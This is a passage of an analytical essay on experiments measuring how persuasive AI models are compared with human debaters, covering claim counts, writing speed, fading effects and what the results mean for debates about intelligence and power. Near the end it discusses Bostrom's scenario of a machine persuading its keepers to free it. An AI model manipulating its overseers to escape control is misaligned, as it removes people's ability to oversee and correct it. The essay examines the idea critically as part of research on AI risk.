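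But the number of claims cannot be the whole explanation. After coaching, the debaters made fewer than five checkable claims per conversation but tied with a slowed AI system that made about 12. If each tripling of claims added about 4 points, as it did between the slowed and full-speed models, the AI system should have led by about 3.6 points. The debaters were more persuasive per claim, perhaps because they chose better claims or answered the listener more closely.

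Other experiments also suggest that models gain little from knowing about the particular person. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 information about each reader, but its tailored messages were not significantly more persuasive than general ones. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than one generic message. The result on tailoring agrees with the larger *Levers* experiments, but the result on interaction conflicts with them.

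People's reading speed limits how much a model can gain by writing faster. At full speed, the models wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, which would take around eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Three times as many words would take 24 minutes, but conversations typically lasted 14. A faster model would therefore gain little by writing even more. It would have to choose better arguments, and these experiments show no sign that any model chooses them better than the best humans do.

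### How far the results carry beyond the experiments

AI's persuasive effect fades within months. When the researchers contacted listeners again after five to ten months, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That was still 1.5 points larger than the human persuaders' effect, which had almost vanished. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, listeners who had talked to the AI system gave no more of a new bonus than the others did. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, though people who use a chatbot every day could have hundreds of them.

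Getting people's attention may be harder than persuading them. The listeners were paid volunteers from an online survey site. In the *Levers* experiments, they could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average, so the conversations held their interest. But people who sign up for surveys may be more willing than others to discuss politics with a stranger. If only 1 in 20 voters would hold such a conversation unpaid, a 13.9-point effect would shift average opinion among all voters by about 0.7 points.

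Some features of the experiments also favoured the AI systems. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-generated text out of the human persuaders' messages, and the human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A real campaigner could paste in prepared facts, which would reduce the AI's speed advantage. The human persuaders were also strangers to their listeners, and people may listen more to a friend or a doctor they already trust.

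People might discount an argument if they knew it came from a machine. The experiments do not test this, because nobody told the listeners who their partner was, although a 294-word reply within a second probably gave many of them a clue. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. That experiment used single messages, and people may react differently to a label on a long conversation with a machine that is trying to change their minds.

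### What a lead from speed means for the three views

Sceptics can point out that models persuade no better than the best humans when both work at the same pace, which is close to their claim that humans are already near the limit of persuasion. But the slowed models, without any preparation, matched debaters who had spent about 16 hours on preparation and coaching. An actor can also run thousands of copies of such a model, whereas only a few dozen debaters are that good. The sceptics' prediction is hardest to refute for high-stakes decisions, because no experiments have tested it there.

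These results give some support to the view that intelligence brings power, but less than they may appear to. Yudkowsky uses "intelligence" broadly enough to include recalling and arranging facts instantly, which machines plainly do better than people. Bostrom's argument requires more, because a machine that talks its keepers into freeing it would have to overcome strong and informed resistance. That is a different skill from persuading people with many facts about a policy they have thought little about. In these experiments, the AI system's lead was 7.0 points among listeners who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more, so it might be smaller against a wary expert.

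Persuasive AI may also give influence to the people who control it rather than to the AI itself. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that power could go to whoever can pay for the most persuasive systems, or to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. This resembles Patel's account, in which power depends on the position a person or institution already holds.

The results favour the third view on method, since human data poorly predicted how persuasive AI models would be. Extending the human correlations in a straight line predicts that a person ten standard deviations above average in IQ would beat an unprepared member of the public by about 2 points, but current models beat the public by about 9, mostly because they write faster. Differences in writing speed between people are so small compared with the gap between people and machines that no study of human persuaders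 could have shown how much speed matters.
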